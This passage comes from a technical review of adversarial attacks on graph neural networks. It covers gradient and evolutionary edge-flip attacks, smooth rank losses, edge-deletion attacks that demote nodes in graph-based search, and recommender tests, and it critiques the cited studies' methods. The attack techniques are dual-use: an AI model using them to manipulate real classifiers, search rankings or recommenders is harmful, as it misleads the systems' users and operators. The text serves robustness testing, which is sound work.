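The gradient step raises the probabilities of promising flips. The attack then subtracts a number $c$ from each value and clips the results, setting those below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. The number $c$ is just large enough to keep the sum of the clipped values within the budget. For example, if the budget is one flip and the gradient step gives three pairs the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, subtracting $c$ = 0.33 from each leaves 0.57, 0.37 and 0.07, which sum to one apart from rounding. At the end, the attack draws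 several sets of flips from the final probabilities, rejects any that exceed the budget and keeps the most harmful set.

PGD needs white-box access and, like FGA, has a memory problem, because it stores a probability for every pair of nodes. It can also find a combination of fractional edges that is more harmful than any real graph, where each edge is either present or absent. A tester can detect this by comparing the loss before and after sampling the final edge flips.

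Geisler and colleagues' own attack, PR-BCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent), solves the memory problem by working on a random block of $b$ pairs:

1. It draws $b$ random pairs and sets their flip probabilities to zero.
2. It takes a PGD step on these pairs only.
3. It replaces the pairs whose probability is zero with new random pairs. If more than half the block has nonzero probabilities, it drops the lowest until it can replace half.
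4. After a set number of rounds, it stops replacing pairs and fine-tunes the probabilities that remain.
5. It returns to the round with the highest loss and draws the final flips.

The memory for the attack itself now grows with $b$ instead of the square of the number of nodes. This made global attacks possible on Products, a graph of 2.4 million nodes whose full adjacency matrix would take 24 terabytes. Changing about 2 percent of its edges pushed accuracy below 60 percent, the level of an MLP that ignores the edges. On arXiv, training and attacking the model took less than two minutes in total. The local version for PPRGo ran on the graph of 111 million nodes with 11 GB of memory.

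PR-BCD loses little effectiveness on small graphs compared with PGD on the full matrix. On Cora-ML, with a budget of 10 percent of the edges, PGD reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.7 to 66.2 percent, and PR-BCD reduced it to 64.5 percent. GR-BCD, a greedy variant that flips the best pairs in each random block, reduced it to 62.2 percent.

On large graphs, the random blocks can miss the most harmful node pairs. Even if an attack on arXiv replaced its whole block of 3 million pairs in each of 500 rounds, it would cover only about a tenth of the graph's 14.3 billion pairs. PR-BCD still works because many different sets of edits do serious damage, but a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. Geisler and colleagues found that block size mattered more on larger graphs and that extra rounds could strengthen the attack.

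### Choosing the loss

Accuracy changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient, which means an attack on it needs a surrogate loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the correct class. This often works well enough for a single target. In a global attack, however, many nodes share one budget of edge changes, and the loss determines which nodes the attacker targets.

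Consider a classifier with two classes and three nodes. Node $u$ is barely classified correctly, with a margin of 0.1. Node $v$ is misclassified by a wide margin, −3, and node $w$ is classified correctly by a wide margin, 3. Flipping one edge can lower any one of these margins by 0.5. For a margin $m$, cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, the Carlini–Wagner loss, borrowed from attacks on image classifiers, is $\min(-m, 0)$, and the tanh margin is $\tanh(-m)$. The table shows how much each loss rises for each node after the flip.

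| Node | Margin before | Margin after | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.27 | 0.10 | **0.48** |
| $v$ | −3.0 | −3.5 | **0.48** | 0 | 0.003 |
| $w$ | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.03 | **0.50** | 0.008 |

Only the flip at $u$ reduces accuracy. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy would choose $v$, which the model already misclassifies, and one who maximizes the Carlini–Wagner loss would choose $w$, which the model still classifies correctly after the flip. The tanh margin is nearly flat for nodes far from the decision boundary on either side, so an attack that uses it favors nodes near the boundary.

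The same waste shows up in real attacks. When Geisler and colleagues attacked a one-layer GCN on PubMed with cross-entropy and a budget of 1 percent of the edges, much of the budget went to nodes the model had already misclassified. In some runs, cross-entropy kept rising while accuracy recovered almost to its clean value, so a tester who watched only the loss would have thought the attack was working.

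Geisler and colleagues also tried masked cross-entropy, which averages only over nodes that the model still classifies correctly. In a greedy gradient attack on PubMed, accuracy fell about twice as much as with ordinary cross-entropy. (Elsewhere they put the gain at more than 200 percent, which would mean at least three times the effect.)

The masked loss hardly improved PGD. Once a node is misclassified, it drops out of the loss, and the gradient no longer raises the probabilities of the flips that caused the error. PGD still subtracts $c$ from those probabilities in every round, so they shrink until the node is classified correctly again. The tanh margin prevents this oscillation because its gradient keeps raising the probabilities for a while after the node crosses the boundary. Geisler and colleagues therefore used the masked loss for greedy attacks and the tanh margin for PGD and PR-BCD.

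### Evolutionary search

EvA does without a stand-in for accuracy. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps many candidate solutions, combines the better ones and adds random changes. Each candidate is a list of up to $B$ flips. In most of Akhondzadeh and colleagues' experiments, the search worked as follows:

1. It creates 1,024 random lists, in which every flip has at least one end at a node under attack.
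2. It runs the model on each edited graph and records the accuracy.
3. It repeatedly draws two lists at random and picks the one with the lower accuracy as a parent.
4. It cuts pairs of parent lists at 30 random points and joins the pieces into new lists.
5. It replaces each flip with a probability of 1 percent. The new flip must have one end at an attacked node that the model still classifies correctly.
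6. It keeps the best lists and returns to the second step, 500 times in all.

EvA needs about 512,000 evaluations of edited graphs, although it can join many of them into one large graph and evaluate them in a single pass. The attacker needs the graph, the model's predictions and the correct labels of the attacked nodes, but no gradients or weights. A real black-box attacker could rarely make so many queries unnoticed, so the method suits an operator testing their own model.

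The abstract of the version that Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026) published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, claims an additional accuracy drop of about 11 percent on average over the best earlier attack. It does not say whether this means percentage points. The 2025 preprint gives these accuracies for a GCN on Cora-ML, which had a clean accuracy of 81.1 percent:

| Budget | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
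|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after PR-BCD | 76.4 | 73.2 | 66.5 | 58.5 | 52.7 | 47.2 |
| Accuracy after EvA | 74.8 | 69.0 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.7 | 35.4 |
| Difference in points | 1.6 | 4.2 | 13.5 | 16.5 | 15.0 | 11.8 |

The differences average 10.5 percentage points, or 18 percent relative to the accuracy after PR-BCD, so the abstract's figure is probably in points. The budgets here are shares of the edges that touch the attacked nodes, which make up a tenth of the graph's nodes. They are not comparable with Geisler and colleagues' budgets, which are shares of all edges.

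The choice of objective explains much of EvA's strength. At a budget of 10 percent, a basic genetic search with a different loss left the GCN with 76.9 percent accuracy. Adding targeted replacement of flips alone lowered this to 68.8 percent, and switching the objective to accuracy alone lowered it to 48.3 percent. Both changes together gave the 42.0 percent in the table.

On PubMed, EvA and PR-BCD performed about equally well when given the same running time of less than a minute, so an evaluator who has only a minute gains little from EvA. With more rounds or more candidates, EvA kept improving, while PR-BCD barely changed.

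On arXiv, the basic version of EvA was slightly weaker than PR-BCD at a budget of 1 percent. It reduced accuracy to 66.9 percent, while PR-BCD reduced it to 66.3 percent. Akhondzadeh and colleagues then split the target nodes into groups and attacked the groups one after another, each with its share of the budget. This lowered the accuracy under EvA to 61.1 percent. Splitting the nodes also strengthened PR-BCD, but EvA remained the stronger attack.

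Accuracy fails as an objective when there is only one target, because every unsuccessful list of flips has the same value, even if some are closer to succeeding. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used the tanh margin in this case, which requires access to the model's scores. PR-BCD did better with a budget of one flip and EvA with two or more. With up to ten flips per target on Cora-ML, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two.

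### Graph transformers

A gradient attack also requires a model that can process fractional edges, and many newer models cannot. In a graph transformer, every node can use information from every other node, whether or not an edge connects them. The model receives the edges through positional encodings, extra inputs that describe a node's place in the graph, such as its degree or its distance from other nodes. Degrees and distances are whole numbers, so an edge with a weight of 0.4 has no defined effect on them.

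*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch et al., 2025) builds differentiable versions of five graph transformers to make PR-BCD usable on them. Each version must match the original model's predictions on every real graph, change continuously between graphs and need little more computation. Graphormer, one of the five, learns a separate vector for each possible degree. If a node has an expected degree of 3.4 during the attack, its vector is 60 percent of the degree-3 vector plus 40 percent of the degree-4 vector.

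The results depended heavily on the task:

- CLUSTER consists of artificial graphs in which the model must assign every node to one of six groups. The new attacks were the strongest except at the smallest budgets. At small budgets, the transformers withstood attacks better than ordinary GNNs. Even random flips did considerable harm, because only one node in each group has a label and the model depends on the edges around it.
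- Reddit Threads asks whether a whole graph represents a discussion. Random search never worked well there, even with as many runs of the model as the gradient attacks had. The gradient attacks drove the accuracy of most models close to zero when they could change up to 80 percent of the edges.
- UPFD contains trees of retweets, and the model must decide whether the news at the root is fake. Changing 2 percent of the edges could halve a model's accuracy, and a GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers.

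In the UPFD experiment, the attacker inserted existing users from other trees and left the original edges alone, so the 2 percent refers to links that attach new nodes. This figure should be compared cautiously with other edge budgets because it does not directly measure the effect of flipping edges between nodes already in the graph.

Testing a model with only one attack can make it look more robust than it is. On Reddit Threads, edits planned against a GCN harmed SAN, a transformer, more than the attack designed for SAN did. Foth and colleagues suggest that their approximation of SAN's encodings may add noise to the gradients.

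### Replacing the class loss with a rank loss

To attack a ranking, the tester can keep the search and change the loss. The number of rivals above the target $t$ changes in jumps, as accuracy does, but a smooth function can replace each jump:

$$\tilde{r}_t = 1 + \sum_{j\neq t} \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{s_j - s_t}{\lambda}\right), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of node $j$. A rival that scores far above the target adds almost 1, one far below adds almost 0, and one with the same score adds 0.5. The number $\lambda$ sets how quickly the value changes between these extremes. An attacker maximizes $\tilde{r}_t$ to demote the target and minimizes it to promote the target.

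The formula resembles the tanh margin. Since $\text{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{2}(1+\tanh\frac{x}{2})$, each term is a rescaled tanh of the gap between a rival and the target. The loss therefore concentrates on rivals close to the target, just as the tanh margin concentrates on nodes close to the class boundary. With $\lambda = 0.05$, it gives these values for the first example, where the rivals score 0.80 and 0.50:

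| Edges deleted | Score of $t$ | Rank | $\tilde{r}_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.664 | 2 | 1.97 |
| $t$–$a$ | 0.316 | 3 | 2.98 |
| $t$–$b$ | 0.894 | 1 | 1.13 |
| Both | 0.600 | 2 | 2.10 |

The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the length of the list. Suppose the target ranks first among PubMed's 19,717 papers and every rival scores 0.3 less. With $\lambda = 0.05$, each rival adds 0.0025 to the smooth rank, but together they add 49, so the smooth rank is 50. An attack could then raise the loss by moving thousands of distant rivals slightly closer without changing the target's rank. If $\lambda$ is too small, no rival is close enough to produce a useful gradient. A tester can start with a large value and reduce it during the attack, or count only the rivals just below the target. The tester should still use the exact rank to choose which of the final edits to keep, because the smooth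 value can rise without a demotion, as the last row of the table shows.

The gradient has to include the rivals' scores as well as the target's, because each $s_j$ also depends on the edges. An attack that differentiates only $s_t$ misses ways to demote the target by promoting a rival. Including the rivals' scores adds little computation for a GNN that embeds the whole graph at once, since one run already produces every node's vector.

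With this loss, FGA, PGD and PR-BCD work as before. Metattack can use it when the operator retrains the embeddings after the edit. Nettack needs more adaptation because cosine similarity divides by the embedding's length, which makes the scores nonlinear. Greedy brute force and EvA do not need a smooth loss and can use the exact rank. For a single target, the rank guides them better than accuracy does, since it can take thousands of values instead of two. But the rank does not change when an edge flip moves the target's score without crossing a rival's, and the smooth loss can then separate candidates with equal ranks.

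A node has a different rank for every query, but a class margin doesn't depend on the query, so keeping the class loss would not test ranking. In the example with three neighbors, suppose the classifier chooses class 1 when the first coordinate of the embedding is larger. Deleting the edges to $a$ and $b$ then changes the target's label from class 1 to class 2. It also lowers the target's score for the query (1, 0) from 0.848 to 0.600, but raises its score for the query (0, 1) from 0.530 to 0.800. A classification test would count this edit as one successful attack, even though it could demote the target in one search and promote it in another.

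The tanh margin also barely changes once the model confidently misclassifies a node, although further edge flips could lower the node's rank by many more places. Another problem is that a global attack with this loss chooses nodes near a class boundary, which may have no rivals with similar scores.

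## Demoting a node in search by deleting its edges

Two studies from Toronto attack search directly and measure how many places the target node falls in the ranking. In both, the attacker tries deleting edges, observes how each deletion affects the target, and trains a small neural network, the scorer, to predict these effects. Neither study uses the gradient of a rank loss.

### Learning from trial deletions

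In *Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval*, the scorer is an MLP. For an edge $e$ between nodes $i$ and $j$, its input is

$$\mathbf{h}_e = \left[\,\text{AGG}(\mathbf{z}_i, \mathbf{z}_j)\;\Vert\; d_i, d_j\,\right]$$

where AGG combines the two embeddings into one vector and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the degrees, which are optional. The label for each edge is the rank change $\Delta r$ that follows its deletion. Training mainly teaches the scorer to put a target's edges in the right order. Whenever deleting edge $e$ does more harm than deleting edge $e'$, the loss includes the term

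$$\log\left(1+\exp\left(-(\hat{s}_e-\hat{s}_{e'})\right)\right)$$

which is small if the predicted score $\hat{s}_e$ is well above $\hat{s}_{e'}$. To attack, the method scores all the target's edges and deletes the $B$ highest. Even with perfect predictions, adding up separate effects can miss the best set. In the earlier example with three neighbors, the method would cut off $a$ and one other neighbor, although cutting off $b$ and $c$ does more damage.

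Hosseini and colleagues add random sampling of the target's surroundings:

1. They measure the average similarity between the target and its queries, delete each of the target's edges in turn, and measure again. The label is the loss of similarity, with any gain counted as zero.
2. They draw several small subgraphs around the target, each a random selection of nodes within a few steps of it.
3. They train the scorer to predict an edge's label from its features in each subgraph that contains it.
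4. To attack, they draw subgraphs again, average the predictions for each edge and delete the $B$ edges with the highest averages.

They argue that an edge's influence depends on which neighborhood the search system uses. But the trial deletions take place on the full graph, so an edge has the same label in every subgraph. (The introduction describes deletions inside each subgraph, which contradicts the method section.) The averaging can therefore smooth out variation in the features, but the scorer gets no examples of an edge's influence changing with the neighborhood. No experiment compares the method with a version that uses a single neighborhood, so the benefit of sampling is unknown.

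The labels also measure similarity instead of rank, so they miss any demotion that happens because a competing node rises. The scorer's predictions are never negative, so they provide no reason to stop the attack before it has used the whole budget, even if the remaining deletions would help the target.

The manuscript by Hosseini and colleagues is marked as submitted to WWW 2026, a web research conference. A co-author's lab lists it under the conference's proceedings but gives no year, page numbers or DOI, so its publication status is unclear. The lab's summary mentions countermeasures, but the manuscript contains none.

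### How often and how far the targets fell

The first study trained a GCN and GraphSAGE, the GNN that Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec introduced, without class labels. It compared the scorer with three main baselines: Degree, which chooses edges by the neighbor's degree; PageRank, which chooses them by the neighbor's personalized PageRank; and VIKING, a gradient-based poisoning attack on node embeddings. The table gives the percentage of targets each attack demoted.

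| Attack | GCN, Cora | GCN, CiteSeer | GCN, PubMed | GraphSAGE, Cora | GraphSAGE, CiteSeer | GraphSAGE, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer | 60 | 81 | 79 | 53 | 85 | 81 |
| Degree | 38 | 61 | 67 | 36 | 57 | 70 |
| PageRank | 38 | 58 | 71 | 36 | 52 | 73 |
| VIKING | 29 | 47 | 61 | 29 | 43 | 65 |

The scorer beats the better heuristic by 22 percentage points on Cora with the GCN, but by only 8 on PubMed. The paper gives no budget for these success rates and no figure for random deletion, so it is hard to tell how far the 38 percent for Degree on Cora exceeds chance. Every attack succeeded more often on CiteSeer than on Cora, although CiteSeer is sparser, which counts against the paper's suggestion that the heuristics work better in denser graphs.

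Hosseini and colleagues tested two other embedding models, EPAGCL and GCA. Both are contrastive methods, which learn without labels by altering the graph and training a GNN to give each node similar vectors across versions. This table compares ARDs for one and five deletions, and the last column shows the scorer's result at $B=5$ divided by the number of nodes.

| Graph and model | Scorer, $B=1$ | Scorer, $B=5$ | Degree, $B=1$ | Degree, $B=5$ | Random, $B=1$ | Random, $B=5$ | Scorer's share of list |
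|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed, EPAGCL | 23.3 | 76.8 | 14.6 | 27.6 | 2.8 | 13.7 | 0.39% |
| PubMed, GCA | 37.8 | 81.1 | 10.6 | 25.0 | −2.6 | −14.4 | 0.41% |
| Amazon-Photo, EPAGCL | 5.7 | 15.3 | 3.8 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.20% |
| Amazon-Photo, GCA | 5.2 | 12.8 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.17% |
| CoraFull, EPAGCL | 5.9 | 17.0 | 4.9 | 10.9 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 0.09% |
| CoraFull, GCA | 11.4 | 28.3 | 2.8 | 13.2 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 0.14% |

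The scorer caused the largest average demotion in all 30 combinations of graph, model and budget. Hosseini and colleagues also claim that its deletions reinforce one another, but their numbers do not support this. On PubMed with EPAGCL, the first deletion lowers the target by 23.3 places, and the next four add 15.5, 14.4, 13.1 and 10.6. With GCA, the fifth deletion adds only 3.6. One would expect diminishing returns because the attack removes the most harmful edges first and because targets run out of edges.

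### What 77 places mean

The largest demotion with EPAGCL, 76.8 places, is less than half a percent of PubMed's 19,717 nodes. *Manipulating Black Box Networks for Centrality Promotion*, a study of attacks that raise a node's rank, also switched from absolute rank changes to relative ones. But this percentage doesn't show whether the demotion matters, since falling 77 places from 3rd hides a paper from most searchers, while the same fall from 9,000th changes little. The required change in score can also be tiny. If the similarities of all PubMed nodes were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a loss of 0.004 would lower a target by 77 places.

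Neither study reports clean ranks, but the published averages give a lower bound on their average. On PubMed with GCA, one baseline raised the targets by an average of 39.85 places at $B=5$. A target in place $r$ can rise at most $r-1$ places, so the average clean rank was at least 40.85, and the targets did not all start on the first page of results. They could have started anywhere from the top few hundred to the middle of the list.

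Neither study reports how it chose its targets or how many it attacked. The targets' degrees matter as much as their ranks, because once the budget reaches a target's degree, the scorer and random deletion both remove all its edges and leave the same graph. On PubMed with GCA, the ARDs of the two attacks still differ by 95.5 places at $B=5$. If half the targets had five edges or fewer, the attacks' effects on the other half would have to differ by 191 places on average to produce this gap, unless randomness in training contributed.

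Hamidi Rad, Khosrojerdi and Bagheri (2025) describe a toolkit for such tests in *ROKSANA*. Two of them also worked on the second Toronto study. Their example code appears to draw a random tenth of the nodes, uses a node's own features as the query, and attacks that same node. The studies may have used a different procedure. If they used this one, most PubMed targets would have had only a few edges, and many would probably have started near the top of the results for their own query.

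The example code also trains a new GCN after the attack. Two training runs can give different rankings even on the same graph, so part of each $\Delta r$ may come from retraining rather than from the deleted edges. A control would retrain the model on the unedited graph with several random seeds and measure how far the targets move. Hosseini and colleagues report no such control and no error bars. On PubMed, the Degree attack demoted targets by 24.3 places with three deletions and 22.8 with four, and without repeated runs we can't tell whether the fourth deletion made the demotion smaller or the difference is noise.

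### Deletions that raise the target

On PubMed with GCA, these attacks were all meant to demote the targets, but random deletion raised them at every budget, including by 14.4 places after five deletions. At the largest budget, VIKING raised them by 13.0 places, Nettack by 30.1, and the link-prediction baseline by 39.9.

Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to noisy edges and add that sparse graphs are more prone to it, because each edge matters more there. *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) supports the noisy-edge explanation. It deleted edges predicted to be harmful to a linear GCN, and the model's accuracy rose from 81.0 to 82.0 percent on Cora, from 78.9 to 79.7 on PubMed and from 71.9 to 73.7 on CiteSeer. These results are for predicting class labels, not ranking, but they show that a model can do better without some of its edges.

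Sparsity explains the pattern less well, because CoraFull is much sparser than Amazon-Photo but has no negative averages, while Amazon-Photo has eleven. The embedding model seems to matter more. On Amazon-Photo, the link-prediction baseline raised targets by 5.7 places with EPAGCL and lowered them by 2.5 with GCA.

Another possible reason this baseline promoted PubMed targets more than random deletion did is the way it chooses edges. It deletes the edges that a link-prediction model scores as least likely. These tend to connect dissimilar nodes, so the target's remaining neighbors resemble it more closely. If the query also resembles the target, the target's embedding moves toward the query and the target ranks higher. A tester could check this by measuring the similarity between the query and each deleted neighbor.

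These results mean that an attacker who deletes edges carelessly can raise the target's rank instead of lowering it. They also mean that a tester can't treat an average rank change near zero as evidence of a stable ranking, because half the targets could have risen 50 places while the other half fell 50.

### What the theorem on degree rules out

The first study presents a theorem to explain why simple heuristics fail. It states that for a connected graph and a fixed target, no monotonic function $g$ satisfies

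$$g(d_i, d_j) \propto \Delta r(t, e)$$

for every edge $e$ between nodes $i$ and $j$. A monotonic function only ever rises or only ever falls as the degrees grow. The proof notes that the target's similarity to the query depends on paths of several steps through the graph, which degrees do not describe.

The theorem is too broad as written, because a constant function satisfies the condition in a graph with a single edge. The claim holds for some graphs, such as the first example, where deleting the edges to two neighbors of equal degree had opposite effects on the target's rank.

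This rules out perfect prediction, but a rule based on neighbor degree can still be useful. In Hosseini and colleagues' experiments, deleting edges to low-degree neighbors demoted targets further than random deletion in all 30 combinations. With one deletion on CoraFull and EPAGCL, this rule achieved 83 percent of the scorer's demotion. The first study's scorer can also take degrees as inputs, which would be pointless if they carried no information.

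The paper's theorem concerns only functions of two degrees, so it does not cover PageRank. The paper extends the conclusion to PageRank on the grounds that PageRank captures only direct connections, which is wrong because a PageRank score depends on paths of every length.

### Baselines built for another purpose

The Degree heuristic also beat the more sophisticated baselines in most of Hosseini and colleagues' tests. It demoted targets further than VIKING in all 30 combinations and further than Nettack in 25. Nettack won the other five, all on CoraFull with GCA. NAG-R, another gradient-based attack, finished within the four-day limit in only 15 combinations, and Degree won 14 of them.

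Hosseini and colleagues conclude that Nettack's linear surrogate cannot capture the behavior of modern GNNs. But Nettack chooses edits that lower a class margin, and the edge that best supports a paper's class may not be the one that best supports its rank for a query. VIKING also wasn't designed to lower a target's rank for particular queries. The results therefore show that attacks with other goals demote targets poorly, but they don't show that gradients are a poor guide to harmful deletions. A fairer test would give a gradient attack the smooth rank loss from the previous section and let it delete only the target's edges.

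The methods being compared also need to be allowed the same kinds of edits. Nettack can normally change features and add edges, and NAG-R rewires edges to preserve degrees. Hosseini and colleagues state that all methods had the same budget, but they don't state whether they restricted Nettack and NAG-R to deletions.

### Deleting every edge in turn

Neither study includes the most informative baseline, although both already collect the data for it. To label a target's edges, the attacker deletes each one in turn and records the result. With a budget of one deletion, the attacker could choose the edge whose removal made the target fall furthest. If the measurements are reliable, no scorer can do better on that target.

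The number of trials is small. For a node of average degree, testing each single-edge deletion takes about five rankings on PubMed and 31 on Amazon-Photo, plus the clean ranking. The table gives the number of trials for larger budgets, where the attacker may delete up to five edges.

| Search | Trials for a target with 5 edges | Trials for a target with 31 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Each edge once, as in the studies' training | 5 | 31 |
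| Greedy deletion, with new trials after each choice | 15 | 145 |
| Every set of up to five edges | 31 | 206,367 |

A target with five edges has 31 possible sets of deletions, and trying them all finds the best one. It would also show whether a failed attack missed a deletion that would have worked or whether none existed. In the first study, for example, the scorer failed to demote 40 percent of the Cora targets with the GCN. Trying every set of deletions could have shown how many of those targets could be demoted by deleting their own edges.

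The first paper says its method reduces the work from being proportional to the number of edges times the number of nodes to being proportional to the target's degree. Much of that saving comes from considering only the target's edges, which an exhaustive search could also do. Hosseini and colleagues show that their method scales better than NAG-R, which uses the full adjacency matrix and ran out of time on CoraFull. Trying each of the target's edges would also avoid that problem.

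A scorer becomes useful when it can choose edges for targets on which the attacker has run no trials, because the attacker then needs no new rankings. Testing this requires training the scorer on one set of targets and evaluating it on another. Neither study describes such a split, and Hosseini and colleagues include trial deletions for each target in the work needed for training. If the test targets were also in the training data, the scorer was trained on the answers it was supposed to predict.

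The trials are also harder for an outsider to carry out than one might expect of a "black-box" attack. The outsider would have to delete a real edge, wait for the operator to recompute the embeddings, look up the target and restore the edge before the next trial. Although the attacker doesn't have to retrain a model, the operator may have to do so for each trial. Operators testing their own systems don't have this difficulty.

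### What makes an edge matter

Chen and colleagues estimated the effect of deleting an edge without retraining. They used influence functions, which approximate how a trained model's weights would change if its training data changed slightly. Deleting an edge changes the vectors of some training nodes, so the method treats each affected node as if it left the training set with its old vector and returned with the new one. The estimated change in the weights is

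$$\Delta\theta \approx -H^{-1}\sum_k\left(\nabla\ell(\mathbf{z}_k+\boldsymbol{\delta}_k,\,y_k)-\nabla\ell(\mathbf{z}_k,\,y_k)\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_k$ is the vector of training node $k$, $\boldsymbol{\delta}_k$ is the change in that vector after the deletion, $y_k$ is the node's label and $\ell$ is the loss. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the total training loss with respect to the weights, which measure how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

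Chen and colleagues compared these estimates with the results of retraining on Cora, PubMed and CiteSeer. The Spearman correlations ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 for deletions of edges, nodes and individual training vectors. A small share of the edges had most of the influence. On CiteSeer, edges between high-degree nodes had less influence than others.

This concentration makes targeted deletion effective. When Chen and colleagues deleted the 1 percent of PubMed's edges whose removal was predicted to do the most harm, a GCN's accuracy fell from 79.8 to 69.3 percent. Two other deletion-only attacks left it at 79.4 percent. Chen's estimates could in principle provide labels for a rank scorer without retraining, but they work best with a convex loss, which contrastive models don't have.

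Other deletions barely matter because the rest of the graph provides the same information. D'Angelo, Gullo and colleagues (2026), in *Lethe*, studied edge unlearning, which aims to remove a deleted edge's influence from a trained model without training it again. They rated the edges of a $k$-layer GCN by a measure named WalkCentrality,

$$c_{ij}=\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} p^{(t)}_i\,p^{(k-1-t)}_j, \qquad \mathbf{p}^{(t)}=\hat{A}^{t}\mathbf{1}$$

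where $\hat{A}$ is the normalized adjacency matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The first factor measures how much signal reaches node $i$ after $t$ layers, and the second measures how much spreads from node $j$ in the remaining layers. An edge with a high value lies in a busy part of the graph, where many other paths carry similar signals.

D'Angelo and colleagues deleted the 5 percent of edges with the lowest or highest centrality, applied various unlearning methods, and then tried to detect which edges had been there. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a deleted edge higher than a pair of nodes that was never linked, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For low-centrality edges, one detector reached an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.85 on four of five graphs. For high-centrality edges, its AUC ranged from 0.38 to 0.64. They conclude that the surrounding structure absorbs the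 signal of central edges, while less central edges have strong local effects.

Accuracy barely reflected this difference. When D'Angelo and colleagues deleted half of all edges and retrained a GCN, its accuracy fell only from 91.0 to 88.1 percent on Amazon-Photo and from 82.5 to 82.3 percent on DBLP, a citation graph. Together with the 10-point loss from 1 percent of PubMed's edges, these small drops suggest that the choice of edges can matter far more than their number, although the graphs differ.

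Both results concern classifiers, but they help explain why deleting edges to low-degree neighbors works in rankings. A GCN gives less weight to well-connected neighbors, so a neighbor with one edge counts about seven times as much as a neighbor with 99. But degree doesn't show whether a neighbor brings the target closer to the query, and an attacker who doesn't know this could delete the wrong edge and promote the target.

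### Pushing an expert out of the top ten

*Explaining Expert Search and Team Formation Systems with ExES* (Golzadeh, Golab and Szlichta, 2024) uses edge deletion to explain rankings. Its tool, ExES, looks for the smallest set of collaborations whose removal would push a person out of the top ten in an expert search. Such a set is a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have to be different for the result to change. Finding one amounts to a demotion attack that succeeds when the person drops out of the top ten.

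The search covers links up to two steps from the expert. It first selects the ten links whose removal looks most damaging to the expert's rank and then combines them. At each size, it keeps the 30 most harmful combinations and extends each by another link, up to five links. Keeping 30 candidates makes this beam search less likely than a greedy search to miss links that do damage when removed together.

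Golzadeh and colleagues tested a GNN-based ranker on 100 experts from the top ten in each of two networks. The DBLP co-author network has 17,630 people and 128,809 links, and the GitHub network has 3,278 people and 15,502 links. The researchers asked for five explanations per expert and compared ExES with an exhaustive search that stopped after 1,000 seconds.

| Network | Links removed, ExES | Links removed, exhaustive | Seconds, ExES | Seconds, exhaustive | ExES explanations of minimal size |
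|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 2.09 | 1.73 | 17 | 672 | 93% |
| GitHub | 2.31 | 2.23 | 12 | 154 | 83% |

When the search succeeded, about two deletions were enough on average. But ExES found only 301 of the 500 requested explanations on DBLP and 242 on GitHub. The averages leave out the failures, so they understate how hard it was to demote a typical expert.

The queries may also have made the rankings unusually fragile. Golzadeh and colleagues combined three to five randomly chosen skills in each query, and few people may have matched such a mixture well, so the tenth and eleventh candidates could have had almost the same score. To leave the top ten, an expert in tenth place also needs to drop only one place, while the top expert must drop ten, so the number of deletions should be reported separately for each starting rank.

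Even with these limits, the result is easier to interpret than an ARD of 77 places with unknown starting ranks. Golzadeh and colleagues show that removing a couple of links can take some experts off the list searchers see. The Toronto studies could answer the same question by reporting how many deletions it takes to push each target that starts in the top ten out of it.

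## Testing recommenders and knowledge graphs

A recommender ranks items separately for each user. Each edge in its graph links a user to an item they bought, rated or watched. Attackers can rarely change other users' records, but they can open new accounts, so most tests limit the number of fake accounts instead of the number of edge flips.

### How one interaction moves an item's score

Many of these tests attack LightGCN, which He, Li and colleagues (2020) built by removing the weight matrices and the nonlinear function from a GCN. A user or item in a recommender usually has no features, only an identification number, so these parts have little information to transform. In their experiments, removing both from NGCF, an earlier GNN recommender, raised its recall on the Gowalla dataset of location check-ins from 15.5 to 17.4 percent. Recall is the share of a user's held-out items that appear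 in the recommended list.

One layer of LightGCN computes a user's vector from the items in the user's history:

$$\mathbf{z}_u^{(k+1)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u}}\sum_{i:\,A_{ui}=1}\frac{\mathbf{z}_i^{(k)}}{\sqrt{d_i}}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_i^{(k)}$ is the vector of item $i$ after $k$ layers, $d_u$ is the number of items in the history of user $u$, and $d_i$ is the number of users who have interacted with item $i$. The same rule updates item vectors, with the roles of users and items reversed. Training adjusts only the starting vectors $\mathbf{z}^{(0)}$. The final vector is usually the plain average of the vectors from all layers, including the starting vector, and an item's score for a user is the inner product of their final vectors.

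In an example with a one-layer model, user $u$ has interacted only with item $a$, which has no other users. Both $u$ and $a$ start at (1, 0), so the final vector of $u$ is also (1, 0), and an item's score for $u$ is the first coordinate of the item's final vector. The target $t$ starts at (0.4, 0.8), and its only user, $v$, starts at (0, 1). A rival item $r$ starts at (0, 1), and its only user, $w$, starts at (1, 0).

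| Change | Score of $t$ | Score of $r$ | Rank of $t$ for $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.500 | 2 |
| Add $w$–$t$ | 0.450 | 0.354 | 1 |
| Delete $w$–$r$ | 0.200 | 0.000 | 1 |
| Delete $v$–$t$ | 0.200 | 0.500 | 2 |
| Add $w$–$t$ and delete $v$–$t$ | 0.554 | 0.354 | 1 |

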